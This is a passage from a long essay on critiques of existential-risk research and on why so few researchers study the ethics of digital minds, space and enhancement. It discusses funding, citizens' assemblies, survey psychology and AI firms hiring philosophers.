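The paper makes two criticisms that people often treat as one. The first is that later definitions of existential risk rely on the word "potential", and deciding what counts as potential takes a moral judgement, as it does with Bostrom's "desirable". Toby Ord has proposed that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what to do with its future. Cremer and Kemp object that this order is backwards, because what counts as safe depends on the future people want. Someone who hopes to overcome human biology will see a slowdown in technology as a danger, while someone who wants people to stay as they are may see it as part of being safe.

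Ord's defenders can answer that some dangers, such as a large asteroid, threaten almost every future anyone might want. Cremer and Kemp accept this but think people agree about little beyond extinction, so they want to divide the field into four subjects. Two would cover how likely global catastrophes and human extinction are. "Extinction ethics" would cover whether and why extinction is bad, and "existential ethics" would cover which forms of society are good, now and in the distant future.

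Existential ethics would cover most of what this field studies, including the place of digital minds and the ownership of space. The criticism of definitions is therefore an argument for doing this work openly as ethics, instead of hiding its conclusions in a risk estimate.

The second criticism is about power. Cremer and Kemp call a group an elite if it makes decisions for a population but would be unlikely to result from picking people at random from that population. They say existential-risk research is elitist by this standard. Its main centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco area, billionaires fund much of it, and people in the field advise governments.

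Either criticism could be right without the other. If governments chose researchers by worldwide lottery and paid them equally, the researchers would not be an elite, but "potential" would still be undefined. A few donors would still decide which risks to study even if everyone agreed on a definition.

Cremer and Kemp fear that concentrated power combined with a frightening enough threat could make matters worse. Governments have often used emergencies to take new powers and then kept them. Bostrom has discussed fitting everyone with a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones, in case some future invention lets any individual destroy civilisation. His argument was conditional, but his paper also advised policymakers, and a ruler who wanted the tags could ignore the condition. Cremer and Kemp also think researchers in the field give up too easily on stopping a technology. Research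 on changing the weather as a weapon seems to have declined after a 1970s treaty banned the practice.

Their evidence that money restricts debate comes partly from their own experience. When the preprint appeared, Cremer wrote that senior researchers had tried to stop its publication because they feared offending funders, though she did not know whether the fears were justified. MacAskill publicly offered in response to fund more work of this kind. Some donors had also funded the Global Priorities Institute while Thorstad and Tarsney worked there on objections to longtermism. These examples show that a critic can find support, but there is no record of how many people kept quiet.

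Almost a year before FTX collapsed, Cremer published proposals for reforming effective altruism, including breaking up large funding bodies, relying less on technology billionaires, protecting whistle-blowers, and giving ordinary members some control over grants. An online reply, listed by the podcast Critiques of EA (2023), was titled "The EA community does not own its donors' money". That is true, and donors who lost control of their money might give less. But their legal right to choose doesn't make their choices representative, and because they usually get a tax deduction for their gifts, other taxpayers bear part of the cost and have some claim to a say.

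### Excuses, flattery and eugenics

Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022), by Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach, calls long-termism a possible Trojan horse for the interests of a few. They ask readers to imagine a billionaire whose technology does some harm now and might wipe out humanity later. He worries that governments will regulate the present harm and reduce his profits, so he promotes thinkers who study the distant danger and makes extravagant claims about the technology's distant benefits. The public then believes someone is dealing with the bigger threat and puts up with the harm being done today.

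The story also flatters the billionaire, because it makes a man who sells software one of the few people on whom the fate of the galaxy depends. Kaspersen and Wallach worry that other people can use the sincere arguments of philosophers like MacAskill for selfish ends, but they do not accuse the philosophers of intending any of this.

Survey experiments have found that headlines about catastrophe don't make people less concerned about present harms, but an industry could still use concerns about the distant future to influence legislators. If AI companies generally did this, we would expect them to welcome laws against catastrophic risks, but their record is mixed. In 2024 OpenAI and several large investors opposed a Californian bill aimed at preventing catastrophic harm from the most powerful models, and the governor vetoed it. Anthropic has given $20 million to a group that supports candidates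 who favour AI safety rules.

Kaspersen and Wallach also say that research on profitable but harmful uses of AI struggles to find any funding. They give no figures, and the field's largest donor, Coefficient, also funds work on present-day problems. In 2025 it directed over $1 billion across all its causes, including global health and farm animals. In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends charities that save lives in poor countries, to $1 billion.

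*The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, argues that seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, descend from twentieth-century eugenics. Torres once supported longtermism and helped to write a history of existential-risk research. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres think the movements kept the eugenicists' habit of ranking people by intelligence and their hope of producing a superior kind of being. They blame this outlook for the race to build artificial general intelligence, and would prefer engineers to build systems that do specific tasks and can be properly tested.

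Their evidence includes an uncomfortable passage in Bostrom's 2002 paper, which lists "dysgenic" pressures as a possible existential risk, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children than others. He expected genetic engineering to make the problem irrelevant before it mattered. His racist email of 1996, for which he apologised, makes it harder to treat that passage as a slip.

The usual reply is that an idea's origins don't determine whether it is true. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who created much of modern statistics, were committed eugenicists, and medical researchers still rightly use their methods. Modern transhumanists also want individuals to choose enhancements for themselves, while eugenicists had the state sterilise people against their will. This difference is important, but people may no longer be free to refuse enhancement if employers prefer enhanced workers.

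The history is more useful for spotting where the old mistake of ranking human worth could return. Giving most of the world's resources to digital "super-beneficiaries", for example, would mean ranking beings by their capacity for happiness. Shulman and Bostrom raised this as a problem to solve, and the results of earlier rankings are a reason to be wary of accepting the conclusion. The argument that a mind's material makes no difference to its moral status has the opposite tendency, since it extends concern to beings that people might otherwise ignore.

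### Whether other moral views support the work

Defenders of the field say people don't have to be utilitarians to care about existential risk. Ord appeals to duties between generations and to the virtues of a whole civilisation. The philosopher Stefan Riedener has examined existential risk from the standpoint of Thomas Aquinas's Christian ethics. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns doesn't count the absence of future people as a loss, but she still thinks causing extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could bring.

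Cremer and Kemp accept that these views give reasons to prevent extinction, but deny that they support strong longtermism. They call the non-utilitarian case for it weak "for now". They are probably right, since someone who opposes extinction because dying is painful has no reason to give the next billion years priority over fighting malaria.

But the ethics of far-future technology doesn't depend on strong longtermism either. A Kantian can ask whether a company may delete a copied mind that wants to go on living. Someone who cares mainly about fairness can ask whether the first country to reach the asteroids may keep them, and a religious believer may have firm views about changing human nature. These are questions about rights, ownership and character, on which utilitarians have no special expertise. People with other moral views have reason to study them, though not necessarily to think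 they matter more than anything else.

Critics who want less of this research, such as Gebru and Torres, mostly object to the technology and the people promoting it. But the ethics of far-future technology also includes the question of whether anyone should build a digital mind at all. People who think no one should would benefit from a careful argument for that view, and donors who own shares in AI companies have little reason to fund one.

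Cremer and Kemp, by contrast, say that the case for studying existential risk "has been made", and want people with more varied values to do it. The formula for small fields supports their call for variety. Suppose 120 of the field's 130 researchers share one moral outlook and the other 10 have different ones. If each group starts with knowledge equivalent to the work of 50 people, one more person from the majority adds k/170, and one more from the minority adds k/60, or 2.8 times as much. This assumes that the two groups work on different problems and that their approaches are equally promising (k is the same for both). Even so, a donor who wants her money to achieve more should consider funding people who don't already agree with her.

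### Would citizens' assemblies help?

Cremer and Kemp's most concrete proposal is to put policy recommendations before assemblies of ordinary citizens. In a typical citizens' assembly, organisers pick about a hundred people by lottery so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and region. Over several weekends, the members hear from experts, discuss the evidence, and vote on recommendations.

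A citizens' assembly can handle a difficult moral question, but its influence depends on whoever receives its recommendations. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion, and voters agreed the following year by 66 to 34 per cent. France asked 150 citizens how to cut its carbon emissions, and in 2020 they made 149 proposals. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but his government dropped or weakened many. The members later rated its response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

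Cremer and Kemp also expect assemblies to make better judgements than small groups of experts. They cite a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse group of problem-solvers beats a group of the best individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson has objected that the result follows largely from the theorem's assumptions and doesn't support such broad conclusions. Condorcet's older argument is easier to check. If 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time, but this falls to about 16 per cent if each has only a 45 per cent chance. Nobody knows whether people's chance of being right is above or below 50 per cent when the question is whether a machine can suffer, and members who heard the same misleading expert would make the same mistake, so their votes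 would not be independent.

The case for assemblies is therefore stronger on questions of value than of fact. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI system. About half of the principles overlapped with the company's own. A model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in tests than one trained on the company's, and did about equally well at language and mathematics. Anthropic later added one of the public's principles, about respecting people with disabilities, to the list it used for its products. The public had a small influence, because the company ran the process and decided what to keep.

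In an assembly on far-future technology, every member would be a living human, while those most affected might be digital minds or people not yet born. Climate assemblies have this problem only in part. Members of an assembly on far-future technology could easily decide to keep power for themselves, much as Utah's legislators did when they ruled out legal personhood for AI.

An experiment in Japan suggests a partial solution. Kamijo and colleagues (2017) had groups of three choose between taking more money now and leaving more for later groups. In ordinary groups, 28 per cent chose to leave more, compared with 60 per cent of groups in which one member had to speak for future generations. The stakes were small and the game was simple, but an assembly could copy the idea cheaply by asking a few members to argue for digital minds.

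The French assembly cost more than €5 million, about as much as the world probably spent on the ethics of digital minds in 2024. An assembly on that subject would need researchers to brief it, ideally ones who disagree with each other, and there are only a few dozen to choose from. A government should probably pay for the briefings as well as the meetings, because citizens would have good reason to distrust an assembly on AI rights if shareholders in AI companies had paid for its expert advice.

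## Why do so few researchers work on it?

Few people know enough about digital minds to brief a citizens' assembly, even though many trained philosophers who could learn the subject cannot find an academic job. The shortage therefore comes from something that stops these philosophers from choosing the subject, or stops employers from paying them to study it.

A good explanation should account for why this subject has so few researchers when others that look no more rewarding have many. Number theory, for example, is hard and most of its results have no commercial use, but thousands of mathematicians work on it. The table lists six explanations and what we would expect to see if each were the main cause.

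| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Academic careers penalise the choice | People join when somebody offers grants or posts for this work |
| The benefits go to people not yet born | Governments and companies pay for little of it, and donors who care about future people pay for most |
| People cannot feel how much is at stake | Interest rises when somebody spells out the stakes |
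| The subject is new, and used to be embarrassing | Growth speeds up once respected people endorse it |
| AI safety and AI companies take the same people | The shortage worsens as those employers expand |
| The questions are unanswerable or unimportant | People who try them give up, and extra money buys papers that nobody can use |

Bostrom gave the best-known list of barriers in 2013, when he was trying to explain the neglect of existential risk as a whole. He wrote that the research crosses disciplines, that the largest risks do not suit ready-made scientific methods, and that the work depends on unsettled theory, such as population ethics. He added biases in how people think about the end of humanity, and the temptation to let others pay. Most institutions also improve by learning from their mistakes, which is impossible if a disaster leaves nobody to learn from it. Finally, he feared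 that governments would use threats nobody can measure to justify aggression or costly security agencies, a concern that could by itself give a cautious scholar good reason to avoid the subject.

Bostrom's list leaves out competition from AI employers, who had hardly begun to hire for such work in 2013. It also leaves out the possibility that researchers are right to work on other subjects.

### Careers and grants

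According to Sandberg, academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and the Future of Humanity Institute started with none of these. A young philosopher who wants to design voting rules for minds that can copy themselves has the same problem. No grant panel specialises in her subject, few journals have published anything on it, and she would struggle to define success.

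The disadvantage of lacking a home discipline is the easiest of these to measure. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, examined all 18,476 proposals submitted to an Australian national scheme for basic research between 2010 and 2014. Applicants chose from 1,238 field codes and gave the percentage of the project that belonged to each field they chose. Bromham and colleagues scored the proposals with a measure from biology that gives a higher score to a nature reserve if its species are distantly related and evenly represented. A project split equally between biology and art therefore scores higher than one split equally between biochemistry and genetics. Scores range from 0, for a project in a single field, to a maximum of 1.

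If d is a proposal's score, the curve that they fitted to the results is

chance of funding = 1 / (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403d)).

The estimated success rate was 20.5 per cent for a proposal in one field and 14.7 per cent for one with the maximum score for breadth, so the broadest proposals were about 28 per cent less likely to succeed. The pattern appeared in nearly every field and remained when Bromham and colleagues allowed for the applicants' institutions and the number of investigators.

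It is less clear why interdisciplinary proposals are funded less often. Bammer argues in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded* that reviewers from a single discipline may be ill-equipped to judge how a project will combine disciplines. But Bromham and colleagues note that broad proposals may also differ in quality, and that people from different fields need time to develop a shared language. If the broad proposals were weaker, the panels were right to fund fewer of them.

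On either reading, a penalty of this size cannot explain most of the shortage. If it were the only thing holding the field back, removing it would increase the number of full-time workers from 130, the middle estimate, to about 180. A researcher who met the same penalty three times, when applying for a grant, submitting papers and looking for a permanent post, would do 0.72³ ≈ 37 per cent as well as a colleague who stayed in one discipline. Removing all three penalties would increase the field to about 350 workers, still less than a third of the 2025 count for AI safety. Climate research also combines many disciplines, yet it is a very large field.

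The Australian figures could understate the effect for two reasons. They leave out researchers who never applied because they expected to be rejected, and they measure how broad a proposal is rather than how strange it seems. A study of who may own an asteroid could fall entirely within law and still strike the panel as silly.

The job market probably matters more than grant panels do. In Observer's *The Philosophers Shaping Today's Most Powerful A.I. at Top Firms* (2026), Robert Long of Eleos AI Research says that people with a doctorate in philosophy almost always plan to teach it at a university. He adds that there are more and more places to do philosophy, but not enough to make the job search much less stressful. Applicants for scarce lectureships have good reason to write about whatever hiring committees already value. MacAskill said in an early 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that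 Forethought's kind of research hardly exists within academia, because it covers many disciplines and doesn't aim at journals. A graduate student who wanted to do it would therefore have few supervisors and few posts to apply for afterwards.

### A benefit nobody can charge for

Economists call something a public good if its provider cannot stop anyone from enjoying it and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. Markets supply too little of such goods because each person would rather let someone else pay. Bostrom argues that protection from existential risk is an extreme case, because most of the people who benefit haven't been born. Even a world government that acted for everyone alive would capture only a small fraction of the value. On his cautious figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, the eight billion people now living are fewer than one in a million of those who stand to gain. Future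 people might be willing to pay us enormous sums for a little more effort, but they have no way to do so.

This is true, but a government deciding whether to pay will compare its own benefit with its own cost, regardless of how much of the benefit goes to others. Greaves and MacAskill propose that a billion dollars, well spent, would have at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. Suppose that the catastrophe would kill everyone. The spending would then save an expected 3,400 of the 340 million people in the United States. At the government's own value of $10 million per statistical life, this is worth $34 billion to Americans alone, so the United States would gain by paying the full billion even if it cared nothing for foreigners or for the future. Luxembourg, with about 680,000 people, would save an expected seven lives, worth roughly $70 million, so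 it would do better to wait for a larger country to act. If the United States government declines to pay, it must either doubt the one in 100,000 estimate or not have done this calculation.

The argument works much better for the ethics of far-future technology than for extinction. A fair scheme for dividing up other star systems would save no living American, so by the same accounting it is worth nothing to the present government. Digital minds don't pay taxes or vote, and most of those that might benefit from good laws don't exist yet. As we would therefore expect, fewer people work on the ethical questions than on AI safety, and those working on the ethics rely on private donors with unusual values.

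The public-goods argument explains why no ministry has demanded a theory of rights for copied minds, but not why so few of the philosophers who could write one without funding have done so. Most pure research has no paying customer, and governments still build telescopes to study black holes even though nobody can charge for the knowledge. Philosophers with permanent posts can usually choose their own topics without asking who will benefit.

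### How people judge extinction

Another possibility is that the stakes don't move people. Parfit, who thought the last one per cent of deaths would matter more than the first 99, expected most people to disagree with him. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, found that most did. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most participants put them in that order, and those who did were then asked which difference was greater. Schubert and colleagues classed people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they thought the step from 80 to 100 per cent was worse than the step from 0 to 80.

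Other participants saw different versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third version reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, and a fourth told them that humanity, if it survived, would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table shows what percentage of the participants who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad.

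| Version | British public (1,251 people) | American public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People who put existential risk first (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Excellent future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and forget the future that would be lost. More people notice the loss of the species when the victims are animals, or when sterility ends the species and nobody dies, though the American result for sterility fell just short of statistical significance. In both public samples, people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

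The majority's answer is not necessarily a mistake, since a philosopher who holds a person-affecting view could think carefully and still say that the first 80 per cent of deaths are the greater loss. The result in the last column has two possible explanations. People may devote themselves to existential risk because they find extinction uniquely bad, or they may have learned that view from the friends and newsletters through which Schubert and colleagues recruited them. Only 28 people in this group answered the plain question about which difference was greater.

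If people stay away because nobody has explained the stakes to them, an explanation should help. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. In the first of two experiments with Americans, half of the 1,000 participants began by considering a threat to a city of a million people, to make the scale of human extinction more obvious. The control group said extinction would need a 20 per cent chance of happening this century to be society's top priority. The group that had considered the city said 9.5 per cent, but gave preventing extinction no more priority over healthcare, education and other present concerns than the control group did.

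In the second experiment, some of the 568 participants took a 10-to-15-minute lesson on expected value, with practice questions. Most of them learned the method, but the lesson made no difference to their priorities. It did lower their median estimate of the probability of extinction from 12 per cent to 5 per cent.

The same researchers' surveys suggest that public indifference is an unlikely explanation. The median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5 per cent, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15 per cent. Of the Americans asked, 92 per cent thought humanity could reduce the risk. Bostrom's paper includes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that some kind people, on hearing of the danger, say perhaps our species doesn't deserve to survive. In the surveys, though, only about 7 per cent of Americans and 9 per cent of Chinese participants said extinction would be good.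 The median American wanted the world to spend 11 per cent of its income on preventing extinction, which is more than $10 trillion a year.

People can easily say this in a survey that requires no sacrifice. When 251 Americans ranked eight social problems, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Answers also depend on the setting. The average participant slightly favoured preventing extinction over present concerns in the experiment with the city, but slightly favoured present concerns in the one with the lesson.

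### Whether large numbers numb us

Psychologists also have evidence that people's concern grows more slowly than the number of lives in danger. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, asked 25 people in Britain to imagine being a government minister who could spend up to £100,000 on each of several flood-protection projects. On average, participants gave £13,175 to save one British life, £2,972 per life to save five, and £7.04 per life to save 10,812.

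The budget forced the last figure to be low. Nobody could have given more than £9.25 a head to a group of that size, so participants gave about three-quarters of the maximum. The smaller groups are better evidence, because few participants reached the limit there. Participants gave £14,860 in total to save five lives and about £23,000 to save 32, so they gave less than twice as much to save more than six times as many people. In a brain scanner, the same participants showed weaker responses to news of danger as the number of British people at risk increased, but stronger responses to the possible loss of larger numbers of lottery credits. The result is interesting, but the study had only 25 participants, mostly young and left-leaning, so somebody should repeat it.

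Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, found that people thought it more worthwhile to save a fixed number of lives when fewer were at risk. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated the study in *Numbing or sensitization*. FORRT's online catalogue of replications, in its entry *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, lists the overall outcome as mixed, with three attempts at the first experiment showing the opposite effect. Large numbers probably make people less sensitive to the value of lives in some settings but not in others.

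We would learn little about researchers from even a reliable finding about the public. Few people choose a research topic by counting the lives that depend on it, and cosmologists work with numbers far above 10¹⁶ without losing interest. Psychology could still affect the field through the people who set budgets. Bostrom thought a disaster short of extinction might one day focus their attention. COVID-19 was one such disaster, but publications on global catastrophic risk fell in 2020.

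### Too new, or too embarrassing

A more hopeful reason for the neglect, according to Bostrom, is that many of the key ideas are recent. He wrote that, apart from natural hazards, humanity arguably faced no significant existential risk before the first atomic bomb in 1945, and that the research could not gain support until someone had worked out the concepts. If he is right, the field will grow without anyone having to remove a barrier.

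The newness of the field explains little about why so few people study digital minds. Philosophers were discussing the civil rights of robots in 1964, and sixty years later only a few dozen people worked on the subject. Molecular biologists held an international conference on the dangers of recombinant DNA only three years after first making it. They already had the technique and their own laboratories, which suggests that a subject grows when researchers can do something about it, however old its ideas are.

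Embarrassment is harder to measure, since people seldom say they avoided a topic for fear of looking foolish, but MacAskill's recollections give some idea of it. In 2012 and 2013 he attended the seminars where Bostrom's group discussed drafts of *Superintelligence*. He told 80,000 Hours that he found them frustrating and "pie-in-the-sky" at the time, though he now says they were enormously influential. He was already committed to doing as much good as possible and worked in the same city. If even he thought the subject fanciful, a philosopher without that commitment would have been very unlikely to risk her reputation on it.

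He also says he started Forethought's research partly because AI safety had recently gained legitimacy. By then Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected computer scientists, were warning about advanced AI, and governments had set up institutes to test it. His account fits the idea that stigma had been holding researchers back. But Hinton and Bengio changed their minds because AI had improved, and that improvement would have attracted researchers even if nobody famous had spoken up.

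### The pull of AI companies

In June 2026, Semafor's *AI revolution boosts work for philosophers* quoted a philosophy graduate who thought this was "probably the best time to be a philosopher since Aristotle". Pay has improved for a few. Afisha Daily's *ИИ-компании начали нанимать философов, чтобы они определяли ценности и поведение нейросетей* reports that, according to Business Insider, senior specialists in AI ethics, safety and governance can earn $250,000 to $400,000 a year. The median American philosophy graduate starts on about $52,000. The specialists' pay is also several times what the Global Priorities Institute offered a senior economist. Vacancies for these specialists are still too rare to appear in labour statistics.

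Some well-known people have moved to AI companies. Observer reports that Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy after seven years and joined Anthropic in 2025 to work on the character of its Claude models. Google DeepMind recently hired Henry Shevlin from Cambridge, where he was one of the few academics who specialise in machine minds.

But Shevlin says he will work on machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and readiness for artificial general intelligence. A university would have wanted him to study the same subjects, so his move doesn't shrink the field. Carlsmith's new work on the values an AI system should have is also part of the field. But these moves change who sets the priorities. A company needs to know how its model should answer a suicidal teenager or a corrupt official much more than it needs a theory of property on Mars. We therefore expect companies to draw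 people away from studying space, enhancement and the long-term organisation of society, and to increase the number working on questions about current models.

The quality of the work could suffer as well. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* reports fears of "ethics-washing" and of a rush of low-quality work by people with the wrong incentives. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who once taught Shevlin, told Observer that AI companies are hiring serious people, not only those who would be good at public relations. Both views could be right, since a company can ignore the excellent work of a careful philosopher it employs.

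AI safety probably draws away more potential researchers than philosophy jobs at companies do. Even if half the growth in its policy and governance work between 2022 and 2025 came from better counting, AI safety would still have added 200 people with roughly the right skills, while the whole ethical field had about 130. A graduate who worries about advanced AI and writes well can now find a career in governance, with colleagues, training programmes and several employers. She would have none of these if she worked on the rights of digital minds, so she would have to believe the subject is important enough to make up for that.

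However, competition cannot be the original cause. The ethics of far-future technology was a smaller field in 2005 than it is now, even though no AI company was hiring philosophers then and only a handful of people worked on AI safety.

### Whether they are right to stay away

All these explanations assume that more people ought to be working on the subject. Perhaps the researchers who considered it and chose another were right. Nordmann thought ethicists should stop wasting scarce attention on implausible futures, and many good philosophers who have never read him would agree.

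Some evidence supports researchers who ignore these questions. MacAskill tells 80,000 Hours that forecasters with outstanding records do not share many of his current views about AI and tend to expect the broad trends of the past century to continue. He prefers to reason from the details of how AI is improving, and says that people who reason this way did better on the coronavirus, solar power and AI itself. But he admits that he has tracked this only informally, and it is easy to remember the successes of people one agrees with. If the forecasters are right about the pace of change, many of these questions can wait, and philosophers can sensibly ignore them.

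The Future of Humanity Institute's move from human enhancement to AI is a clearer example of researchers leaving a subject because they thought it mattered less. The move counts against the importance of studying enhancement but in favour of studying AI, which is also part of the field.

It is much harder to tell whether the questions have answers. In the same interview MacAskill points out that companies intend to build AI as good as humans, and asks what a good society would look like with trillions of such beings in it. "I am a moral philosopher," he says. "I have no clue." An optimist could take this as a sign that hardly anyone has tried to answer the question, while a sceptic could reply that even someone who has thought about it for years got nowhere. Most of the field's history is just as ambiguous, because there would be few papers, few students and no journal whether the questions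 were unanswerable or work on them was badly rewarded.

### When money and attention arrived

The best way to separate the explanations is to find a case where one condition changed and the others stayed roughly the same. The FTX Future Fund came close to providing one when it funded hundreds of projects in the first half of 2022, several months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The public was not yet excited about AI, and the philosophical questions were no easier than in 2021. Evidently, people with suitable projects already existed, and a lack of money had been holding back at least some of them.

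However, the fund supported work on many risks, and a grant can go to someone who would have done the research anyway. The ethics budget of the American genome project is a clearer precedent. Scholars joined once they were paid, even though the subject was new and the benefits lay in the future.

The conditions reversed in November 2022, when FTX's collapse removed a major donor and the release of ChatGPT caused a surge of public interest in AI. AI safety continued to grow, so attention and better AI could attract people even after a large loss of funding. The ethical questions gained less. More than a year later, although anyone with a phone could talk to a machine that seemed to have a mind, there were still perhaps a few dozen researchers working on digital minds.

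We would expect this disappointing response if AI safety was taking the available people. It also fits Bostrom's warning that new resources would go to problems that established methods could handle. For example, a computer scientist can test whether a model lies but not whether it suffers. A sceptic would say that people saw both subjects clearly for the first time and picked the one where they could make progress. Funders may have been slow too. In early 2025 MacAskill said that Forethought fell outside the core areas that Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, was then willing to support. A subject just outside a large donor's categories can therefore miss out even when funding for related subjects is growing rapidly.

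Hiring alone will never settle the dispute with the sceptic, because people also accept money to work on hopeless questions. Suppose we begin by thinking it equally likely that the field is badly rewarded and that its questions are unanswerable. New grants appear, and researchers take them. If we had a 90 per cent chance of seeing this in the first case and 60 per cent in the second, our confidence that the field was merely badly rewarded should rise from 50 per cent to

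0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60 per cent.

Now suppose that the grants produce a result that other people find good reason to use. If this had a 50 per cent chance of happening in an answerable field and 10 per cent in an unanswerable one, our confidence should rise to

0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 88 per cent.

The numbers are invented, but a useful result is clearly much stronger evidence than having many people working on a topic. Research on digital minds has produced a few such results, including the checklist of properties that a conscious AI system might have and the arguments behind Anthropic's decision to preserve its old models. Research on space settlement and the organisation of society after advanced AI has produced fewer, and far fewer people have tried.

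The evidence best supports the explanation that there were very few jobs. Almost no university department, ministry or company had a reason to create them, which the public-goods argument partly explains, so scholars worked on subjects that could give them a career. Stigma probably made the shortage of researchers worse before 2022, and competition from AI safety has probably slowed the recovery since. But better AI, respectability and new jobs all arrived at the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the recovery. The psychology of large numbers seems to be a minor cause among researchers.

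Sceptics may still be right about some questions, such as how consciousness arises. A foundation could test their view fairly cheaply on a question that few people have tried to answer. It could pay ten good constitutional lawyers and economists to spend five years designing a constitution for people who can copy themselves, then ask critics who had opposed the grant whether they had learned anything from the work.
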